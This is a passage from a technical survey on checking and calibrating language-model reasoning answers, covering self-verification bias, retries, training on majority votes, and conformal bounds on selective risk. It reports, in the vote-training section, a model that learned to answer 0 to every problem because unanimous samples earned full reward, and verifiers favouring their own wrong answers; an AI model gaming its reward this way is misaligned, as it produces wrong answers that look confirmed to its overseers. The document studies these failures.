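The overlap is likely to be largest when one model both writes and checks the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models judge their own and each other's solutions on nine benchmarks. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, the process verifier alone has a gain of 95.5 − 70 = 25.5 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked those of other models in its family, and largest when it checked those of models from other families. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

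The gains may differ partly because a strong model that checks its own work starts from a high accuracy and has less room to improve. Another reason, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that such models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of outputs from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect of self-checking more carefully, using medical questions about images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. After accounting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, verifiers still had higher odds of accepting their own wrong answers than those of other models.

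Some errors get past more than one verifier. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step checking on difficult open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the result doesn't show that Gemini favours its own work. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators, suggests why such errors get through. Weak generators' mistakes are easy to reject because their solutions contradict themselves, while strong generators carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the solution. A better generator may therefore make fewer mistakes while its verifier accepts a larger share of them.

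A verifier from another family helps most when it is also the better model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares the generator's own uncertainty with two signals from a second model. In four reported pairs, the second model was from another family and at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the generator. The better of its two signals separated right from wrong answers more reliably than the generator's uncertainty in all four, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.77 in one pair. In three pairs where the accuracies were within 8 points, the generator's uncertainty worked better in all three. This fits the earlier finding by Tan and colleagues that larger second models were the most useful.

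### Retrying an answer that fails a check

When an answer fails a check, a system can ask the model to try again. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested this with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that solved 367 of 1,319 GSM8K problems on its first attempt. A detector trained on labelled traces looked for false equations, unused quantities and similar problems. It flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right.

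When a second attempt replaced every flagged answer, it repaired 58 of the wrong ones and spoiled 50 of the right ones, a net gain of 8. Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the share of those that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Retrying gains right answers only if πR > (1 − π)D, which means

π > D / (R + D).

With R = 12.3 percent and D = 74.6 percent, at least 85.9 percent of the detector's flags must be correct to break even. The actual figure was 87.6 percent, just enough. A perfect detector with the same number of flags would have gained only about 66 answers. Repairs were rare because few traces had a good start to build on. Two thirds of the failures contained no false equation, and at most 16 percent had correct steps before their first false one.

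Hegde also tried a selector that chooses between the two attempts. It turns the arithmetic of a trace into a small program, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the program's new result matches the model's answer to the changed question. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats 3 and bakes with 4, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrongly multiplied 16 by 3 and ended with 2 × 41 = 82. When the price was changed to $5, the program gave 205 but the model answered 450, so the trace failed the test. Among traces that could be tested, those that passed were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent overall. However, a trace also passes if the model repeats its mistake on the changed question, so this check can miss consistent errors too. The best selector gained 15 answers, which could be chance (p = 0.09).

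Refusing to answer the flagged questions makes better use of these flags than retrying them. With the 540 flagged answers removed, 300 of the remaining 779 (38.5 percent) are right, compared with 27.8 percent of all first attempts. Second attempts at the flagged questions were right only 14 percent of the time. A stronger model might repair far more of its errors, so the rates R and D need to be measured again for each model.

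Retrying until a check passes can also raise the selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the model gets 90 percent of attempts right on three quarters of the questions and 10 percent right on the rest, which are harder. Overall, 70 percent of attempts are right, as in the earlier example. A check that passes 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones has a selective risk of 4.5 percent on single attempts. If the system allows up to ten attempts, it eventually accepts an answer to 86 percent of the hard questions, and half of those answers are wrong. The selective risk rises to 12 percent. Lu and colleagues treat the single-attempt figure as the limit that endless retrying approaches, which is true only if the questions are about equally hard for the model.

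### Training on votes

Majority answers can also serve as training rewards when no answer key exists. The model samples several answers to a question, each answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward of 1, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. This often works well. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports that it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points over the untrained models, across seven models and five benchmarks. The paper's own reward, which also depends on how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was, raised accuracy by 21.7 points.

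These gains are surprising if one considers a single question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that rewarding the most common answer drives its probability towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. The sampled answers then all agree, so agreement no longer helps to tell whether the answer is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers, with a partly random outcome.

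Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the gains by the combined effect of the whole batch of questions. Each training step adds up the updates from all the questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The combined push from 256 wrong labels is only about 16 times that of one label if they push the model in unrelated directions, compared with 256 times if they all push the same way. In the first batch for one model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82 percent of them.

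The pattern of the errors therefore matters more than their number. Flipping 30 percent of the true labels at random shrinks the expected update to 40 percent of its size but doesn't change its direction. Flipping the same share by a rule that mislabeled the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones ruined the direction. Training on true labels still gave better final results than training on votes. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when many questions share a misconception or when training returns to the same questions until their errors build up.

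Training repeatedly on a small test set creates the second of these conditions. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) used votes to train Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems, agreement rose much faster than when the model was trained with true labels. Accuracy levelled off once agreement neared its maximum. An acceptance threshold set before such training would become far too lenient. Suppose the most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, and receives 90 percent of the votes on those and 50 percent on the others. A threshold of 80 percent then accepts no wrong answers. If training raises every share to 100 percent without changing which answer is most common on any question, the same threshold accepts all 40 wrong answers.

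*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on votes, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to different science problems and earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. In one trace, it correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as the final answer. A statistical certificate for the most frequent answer would quickly pass this 0, while checking whether the answer follows from the steps would reveal the error.

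### Training on verifier scores

Learned scores are a riskier reward if they favour the same kind of response on every question, because their errors then push training in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that updates based on a learned reward model were measurably further from the direction true labels would give than updates based on votes.

The verifier can also lose accuracy as the model changes. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained small models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters over several rounds, updating the verifiers along the way. A verifier that learned only from final answers peaked in its ability to judge steps and then tended to decline, even though it kept receiving new data. Adding step labels in each round worked better. At eight steps per trace, labelling every step of ten traces for each of 10,000 problems would require running continuations from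 800,000 points. *SAPO* instead finds the largest drop in the verifier's score, which probably marks the first error, and runs continuations only from just before and just after that step. This cut the computation by a factor of two to three.

They also paired models and verifiers from different rounds. Errors were least frequent when both came from the same round, so updating only the model can make an existing verifier less reliable.

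## Calibrating the accept-or-abstain decision on answer correctness

CROP uses conformal risk control for flawed steps. The same rule can bound wrong answers instead if a calibration trace counts as a failure when the procedure accepts it and its final answer is wrong. This requires a reference answer for every calibration question but no step labels.

### The answer-error loss

Suppose each trace has a score s, where a higher score means that the answer looks more reliable, and the procedure accepts a trace if s > λ. The loss is

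L(λ) = 1 if s > λ and the final answer is wrong, otherwise 0.

Lowering λ loosens the rule. A right answer has a loss of 0 at every threshold, while a wrong answer's loss changes from 0 to 1 once λ falls below its score. The loss therefore never decreases as the rule loosens, and Cheung and colleagues prove their bound for any yes-or-no loss with this property.

With 99 calibration traces and α = 0.05, the rule again allows four failures. Equivalently, the procedure can sort the wrong calibration answers by score and set λ to the fifth-highest. If the five highest scores are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88, λ is 0.88. If fewer than five calibration answers are wrong, the procedure accepts everything. Under exchangeability, the chance that the next trace has a wrong answer and the procedure accepts it is at most 5 percent. Unlike the α + β bound for a step certificate, this bound has no unknown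 β, because traces with a wrong answer and no annotated error also count as failures.

The 5 percent is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 traces and no tied scores, about one in twenty calibration sets can produce a threshold with a true rate above 9 percent.

The argument also requires a trace's answer to stay the same at every threshold. In *Conformal Thinking* (2026), the threshold decides when a model stops reasoning, so changing the threshold can change the answer. One would then have to check separately that loosening the rule can add errors but never remove them.

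Any score can be used if its formula is fixed before calibration, such as an outcome head's probability, a vote share, or the minimum of the vote share, process score and outcome score. As with CROP, the bound still holds when the score is poor, but the procedure accepts fewer answers. Suppose the score is the vote share, and on 6 percent of calibration questions every sample gives the same wrong answer. No threshold can separate these errors from unanimous right answers, so at α = 0.05 the procedure has to abstain on every question. An outcome head that scores some of these wrong answers lower would allow it to accept answers.

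### Abstaining on whole answers

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduced this loss for language models. The system generates one answer without randomness and ten more with it. It then prompts the model to count how many of the ten match the first, and replies only if that number is high enough. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the rate of wrong replies reliably stayed within the target. On a dataset with long answers, the system abstained less than one that used the answer's log-probability, while on short trivia answers the two were comparable.

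*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same loss to reasoning by calibrating a score-weighted vote on GSM8K. The vote was right on 87.4 percent of the problems when it answered all of them. With abstention allowed, it declined to answer fewer than 5 percent of the problems, and 90.1 percent of its answers were right. It therefore still gave wrong answers to between 9.4 and 9.9 percent of all problems, just within the 10 percent limit.

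A single trace can be enough to decide whether to accept an answer. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to finish its solutions within about 4,000 tokens. They then scored each answer by the average improbability of the least probable tenth of the tokens in the text after the model's thinking, so that many routine steps wouldn't mask a few doubtful ones. On the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH set, calibration with a target of 6.5 percent reduced the share of problems the trained model answered wrongly from 30.3 to 5.8 percent.

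### Why a low overall rate can hide a high selective risk

Chen and Li's result looks less reassuring to someone who receives an answer. The system answered 16.6 percent of the problems correctly and 5.8 percent incorrectly, so about 26 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, even though it met its target.

The two rates differ by a factor that depends on how many traces the procedure accepts:

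selective risk = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted).

If the bound α over all traces is 5 percent and the procedure accepts 25 percent of them, the selective risk can be as high as 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent. In 1,000 traces, this would mean 250 accepted answers, 50 of them wrong. Lowering α to 1.25 percent doesn't guarantee a selective risk of 5 percent, because the stricter threshold accepts fewer traces.

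A system can meet the bound even without any information about correctness. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the overall rate of wrong answers without improving any decision. If a model is wrong 30 percent of the time and the system releases one answer in six at random, only 5 percent of the questions receive a wrong answer, but 30 percent of the released answers are still wrong. A fair comparison between two methods therefore uses their selective risk at the same acceptance rate.

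An operator who pays a fixed cost for each wrong answer can still use the bound over all traces to budget for the total, but someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted answer needs the selective risk.

### Bounding the selective risk

Conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to selective risk, because selective risk can fall as the threshold loosens. Suppose one of the ten highest-scoring answers is wrong, which gives a risk of 10 percent. If the next ten are all right, accepting them lowers the risk to 5 percent. If three of the five after that are wrong, accepting those five raises the risk to 16 percent.

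A method that chooses the loosest threshold at which the calibration errors look acceptable can miss its risk target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact example of this for an earlier method in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. Their own method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and loosens it by a strictly limited amount. Suppose the target is a selective risk of 10 percent, and the starting threshold accepts 40 percent of traces with a selective risk of 5 percent. With 999 calibration traces, about 400 pass the starting threshold, and the less conservative version of the method can loosen the threshold enough to accept at most 20 more.

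A simpler approach fixes the threshold before looking at the calibration labels. Each accepted calibration case is then like a coin flip with an unknown chance r of being wrong. If the calibration set contains m accepted cases and none are wrong, the upper bound on r at 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − r)^m = 0.05.

For m = 300, this gives r = 0.99 percent. If the true selective risk were 1 percent, the probability of getting 300 right answers in a row would be only 4.9 percent. When k of the cases are wrong, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of r at which the probability of k or fewer errors is 5 percent. The next table gives the number of accepted cases required.

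| Wrong answers among the accepted | Bound of 10% | Bound of 5% | Bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

These numbers count only accepted cases. If the procedure accepts a quarter of the traces, getting 300 accepted cases takes about 1,200 labelled questions. Even a good threshold will probably let some errors through. A procedure with a true selective risk of 2.4 percent would make about five errors in 208 accepted cases, so it takes roughly that many cases to show that its risk is below 5 percent.

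The guarantee also depends on the choice of bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) derives its guarantee from both the Clopper–Pearson bound and Hoeffding's inequality, which is easier to compute. For 300 accepted cases without an error, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.1 percent on the error rate, compared with 1 percent from Clopper–Pearson.

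### Choosing the threshold without spoiling the bound

If someone tries 20 thresholds on the calibration set and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that threshold may have done well by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the permitted failure probability by 20. For a bound of 10 percent on the error rate at 90 percent confidence, a single threshold needs 22 accepted cases without an error, while one chosen from 20 needs 51.

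Choosing the threshold on a separate development set avoids this drawback. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 378 problems from MATH-500. Its system samples 32 solutions, translates the leading answers into the formal language Lean, and accepts an answer only if Lean proves it and the proved answers have enough of the votes. The target was a selective risk of 15 percent at 95 percent confidence.

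The calibration set had 151 problems, and there were 125 combinations of thresholds to choose from. With the weaker of two translation models, the system accepted about a fifth of the problems, or roughly 30 in the calibration set. After a correction for 125 combinations, 30 cases with no errors give an upper bound of 23 percent on the error rate. For one combination chosen in advance, 30 cases with one error give a bound just under 15 percent. Accordingly, the corrected method never issued a certificate in 20 random splits of the data, while the method with a development set issued one in 12 of them. With a translation model specialised in proofs, the corrected method issued a certificate in 17 splits and the method with a development set did so in all 20. The system then accepted about 48 percent of the problems, and 98 percent of the accepted answers were right.

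In the same experiment, a simpler baseline that abstained on the basis of confidence alone, without any proofs, accepted 89.4 percent of the problems and was right on 96.9 percent of those. On this benchmark, the formal proofs raised accuracy slightly but greatly reduced the share of problems accepted.

Another option is to test a series of thresholds from strict to loose, each at the full confidence level, and stop at the first failure. The series must be fixed beforehand, and its first threshold can't be too strict. The series in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) started with the ten highest-scoring cases. Even with no errors, ten cases give an upper bound of 20.6 percent on the error rate at 90 percent confidence. This was above the target, so the test stopped without accepting any threshold.

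*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) starts the series at a threshold that should accept enough cases to allow a certificate. Balaji tested the method on GSM8K traces from seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The target error rate was three quarters of each model's own. The method accepted an average of 16 percent of traces across the models and three kinds of score, compared with 5 percent with the Bonferroni correction. These averages are low because the method often accepted nothing. It issued a certificate for only 28 percent of the calibration sets.

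A 90 percent guarantee allows the procedure to fail on 10 percent of calibration sets, and a refusal counts as a success. Balaji points out that if the procedure issues a certificate on only 5 percent of calibration sets, every certificate could be wrong without violating the guarantee. In one of his simulations, it issued certificates in 0.4 percent of cases, and 69 percent of those were wrong. Most of the wrong certificates missed the target only slightly, with a typical true risk 4 to 12 percent above it. He recommends reporting both a procedure's acceptance rate and how often it issues a certificate.

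### What a better score contributes

No score can avoid abstention when the model is often wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the selective risk must be at most α, the procedure has to refuse at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For μ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, this is 26 percent. A perfect score would reach this minimum by accepting all 70 right answers in 100 and about four wrong ones. An imperfect score has to refuse more, because it ranks some wrong answers above right ones.

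Real scores differ widely in how many traces they allow the procedure to accept. Qwen3.5-4B answered 16 percent of GSM8K problems incorrectly. Balaji compared a score based on the model's token probabilities with a linear probe of its hidden states. With a target error rate of 12 percent and the Bonferroni correction, the procedure accepted 11 percent of traces using token probabilities and 39 percent using the probe.

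*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tests a combination of signals on a harder task, translating questions into database queries. At a target selective risk of 30 percent, self-consistency alone gave no usable threshold. Using a combination that included the verdicts of two verifier models, the system answered 27 percent of the questions, with a risk of 24 percent on held-out data. These thresholds carried no formal guarantee, and only the loosest target, 40 percent, was achievable with one.

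An additional signal can help in some cases and hurt in others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that asking a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to check its own answers to science questions raised the share of them it could answer at a 10 percent error rate from 0.9 to 46.3 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same kind of check made two other models' scores less useful.

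### E-valuator and the error it controls

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, address a related decision, which is whether to stop a trace before it finishes. A verifier scores the trace after every step, and E-valuator turns the scores so far into a ratio:

M = P(these scores if the answer will be wrong) / P(these scores if the answer will be right).

A classifier trained on past traces estimates the current trace's chance of success. If that chance is 20 percent and 60 percent of past traces succeeded, then M = (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. E-valuator flags the trace as soon as M exceeds a threshold c.

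If M were exact, it would be an e-process against the hypothesis that the trace will succeed, and c = 1/α would be valid at every step. Because M is an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set c from calibration traces. They take only traces that ended in a right answer, record the highest value of M in each, and choose c so that few of these maxima exceed it. With their settings, limiting false alarms to 10 percent requires at least 49 successful traces.

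The guarantee limits the share of successful traces that E-valuator flags, not the share of wrong answers that pass, so a test that never flags anything would satisfy it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the limit was 40 percent, and E-valuator flagged 31 percent of successful traces and 78 percent of unsuccessful ones. If 60 of 100 traces were successful, about 41 of those would pass, along with 9 unsuccessful ones, and the selective risk would be 18 percent. If only 20 of the 100 were successful, the same test would have a selective risk of 56 percent.

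Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses so that the test limits the share of unsuccessful traces it fails to flag. This comes closer to a bound on false accepts, but calculating a limit on selective risk still requires the model's error rate and the acceptance rate. If 40 percent of traces are wrong and the test accepts at most 5 percent of those, false accepts make up at most 2 percent of all traces. If the test accepts 25 percent of all traces, the selective risk could be as high as 8 percent.

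The original version can save computation, with a known drop in correct answers. On MATH, it used 84 percent of the tokens, and the share of problems solved fell from 57 to 49 percent.

### The procedure from start to finish

1. Fix the whole pipeline. This includes the generator, prompts, sampling settings, number of samples, verifiers, answer-extraction rules, any retries, and the rule that selects the final answer.
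2. Choose the target, the confidence level and the kind of risk to bound. Estimate the acceptance rate from a pilot, and use it to work out how many labelled questions to collect.
3. Draw questions with reference answers from the same source as the questions in actual use. Divide them at random into development, calibration and test sets, keeping all traces for one question in the same set.
4. Use the development set to train or combine the scores and to choose the threshold.
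5. Run the pipeline once on each calibration question. Count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them, and compute the bound. If it exceeds the target, issue no certificate.
6. Run the pipeline on the test set. Report the acceptance rate and the selective risk, both overall and by difficulty and domain.
7. Repeat the calibration with fresh questions after any change to the pipeline or to the source of questions.

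For a bound over all traces, conformal risk control replaces the Clopper–Pearson bound and allows the threshold to be chosen on the calibration set itself. Both methods use the question as the unit, because traces for the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

Calibration should use the output of the whole pipeline, because selecting a trace by its score changes how likely an answer with that score is to be correct. Balaji set thresholds on single traces and applied them to the highest-scoring of 32 traces. For Qwen3-4B with the hidden-state probe, the selective risk rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on selected traces restores the guarantee, but in three of four main tests the procedure then accepted at most 0.5 percent of traces. In the fourth, the acceptance rate rose from 9 to 22 percent because selection had made the answers more accurate.

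Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 questions, and the procedure accepts 400 answers, 9 of them wrong. The bound on the selective risk is 3.9 percent. If the risk on the test set is much higher, the safe response is to look for the cause and calibrate again with new questions. Adjusting the threshold until the test result looks acceptable would make the test set part of the development data.

### Questions without a reference answer

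Calibration requires judging whether each accepted answer is correct. An expert can do this without an answer key, which is expensive for 300 accepted answers but often feasible. The expert can skip the refused answers because the bound on selective risk doesn't use them.

A language model can do some of the grading if people check a sample of its verdicts. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues examined 100 answers by hand for each of their datasets. On the dataset with long answers, a grader based on word overlap made 45 mistakes, while a language model with a suitable cutoff made 4. They then used conformal risk control to allow for the remaining mistakes, which added 5 percentage points to the measured error rate over all questions. The allowance can be much larger for a selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers only. If the procedure accepts a quarter of the traces and all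 the grading mistakes fall on accepted answers, 5 points over all traces become 20 points among the accepted. It is therefore better to check the grader on accepted answers that it marked as right, because only these can include wrong answers that the grader missed.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bounds the error rate among the verdicts that a model judge is confident enough to give. People would still have to grade the answers on which the judge abstains, because leaving those answers out would produce a calibration set of unusually clear cases.

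A formal proof can stand in for a reference answer only after someone has checked that the proved statement expresses the original problem. Bourigault and colleagues audited 45 examples by hand and estimate that only about 43 percent of the statements proved in Lean did so. For one problem with the answer 129, the proved statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129.

Some questions have no right answer, for example because they leave out a necessary fact. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats replying to such a question as a separate error with its own score, threshold and bound. A threshold on the answerability score alone didn't control wrong answers, as the upper bound on them never fell below 31 percent on the models tested.

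### Harder questions, small groups and change over time

A certificate from easy questions can fail on hard ones. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on GSM8K to six other benchmarks, testing 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers, exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The typical selective risk was 94 percent of the model's overall error rate on the new task, so accepting only high-scoring answers was barely better than accepting all of them.

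When questions come from a new source, the best approach is to label some of them and reset the threshold. Chen and Li did this for Omni-MATH without retraining the model, and they estimate that a few hundred labelled problems are enough. Until those labels exist, the system should abstain on questions from outside the calibrated domain, which requires recognising them.

If the mix of easy and hard questions is all that has changed, results by group can help estimate the new risk. Suppose the 400 accepted answers from the earlier example include 340 to easy questions, with 3 wrong, and 60 to hard ones, with 6 wrong. The overall bound of 3.9 percent is valid for this mix, but the observed risk on hard questions is 10 percent. If hard questions accounted for half of the accepted answers in actual use, the selective risk would be about 5.4 percent.

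The 60 hard cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the upper bound on that group's error rate is about 19 percent. Certifying many groups separately also requires a correction for the number of groups. For a 5 percent bound to hold for ten groups at once, each group needs 104 accepted cases with no errors, compared with 59 for a single group. An operator who can't collect that many can merge groups of similar difficulty, choosing which to merge before looking at the errors, or abstain on the groups that remain too small.

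Questions can also change gradually after deployment. A drop in the acceptance rate or a shift in the scores is a useful warning that requires no labels, but the acceptance rate may stay steady while the model becomes confidently wrong on a new kind of question. The operator therefore needs to keep grading a random sample of accepted answers. An e-process lets the operator check the results after every graded answer, but detection can still be slow. If the selective risk rises from 1 to 5 percent, a sample of 20 accepted answers still has a 36 percent chance of containing no wrong answers.
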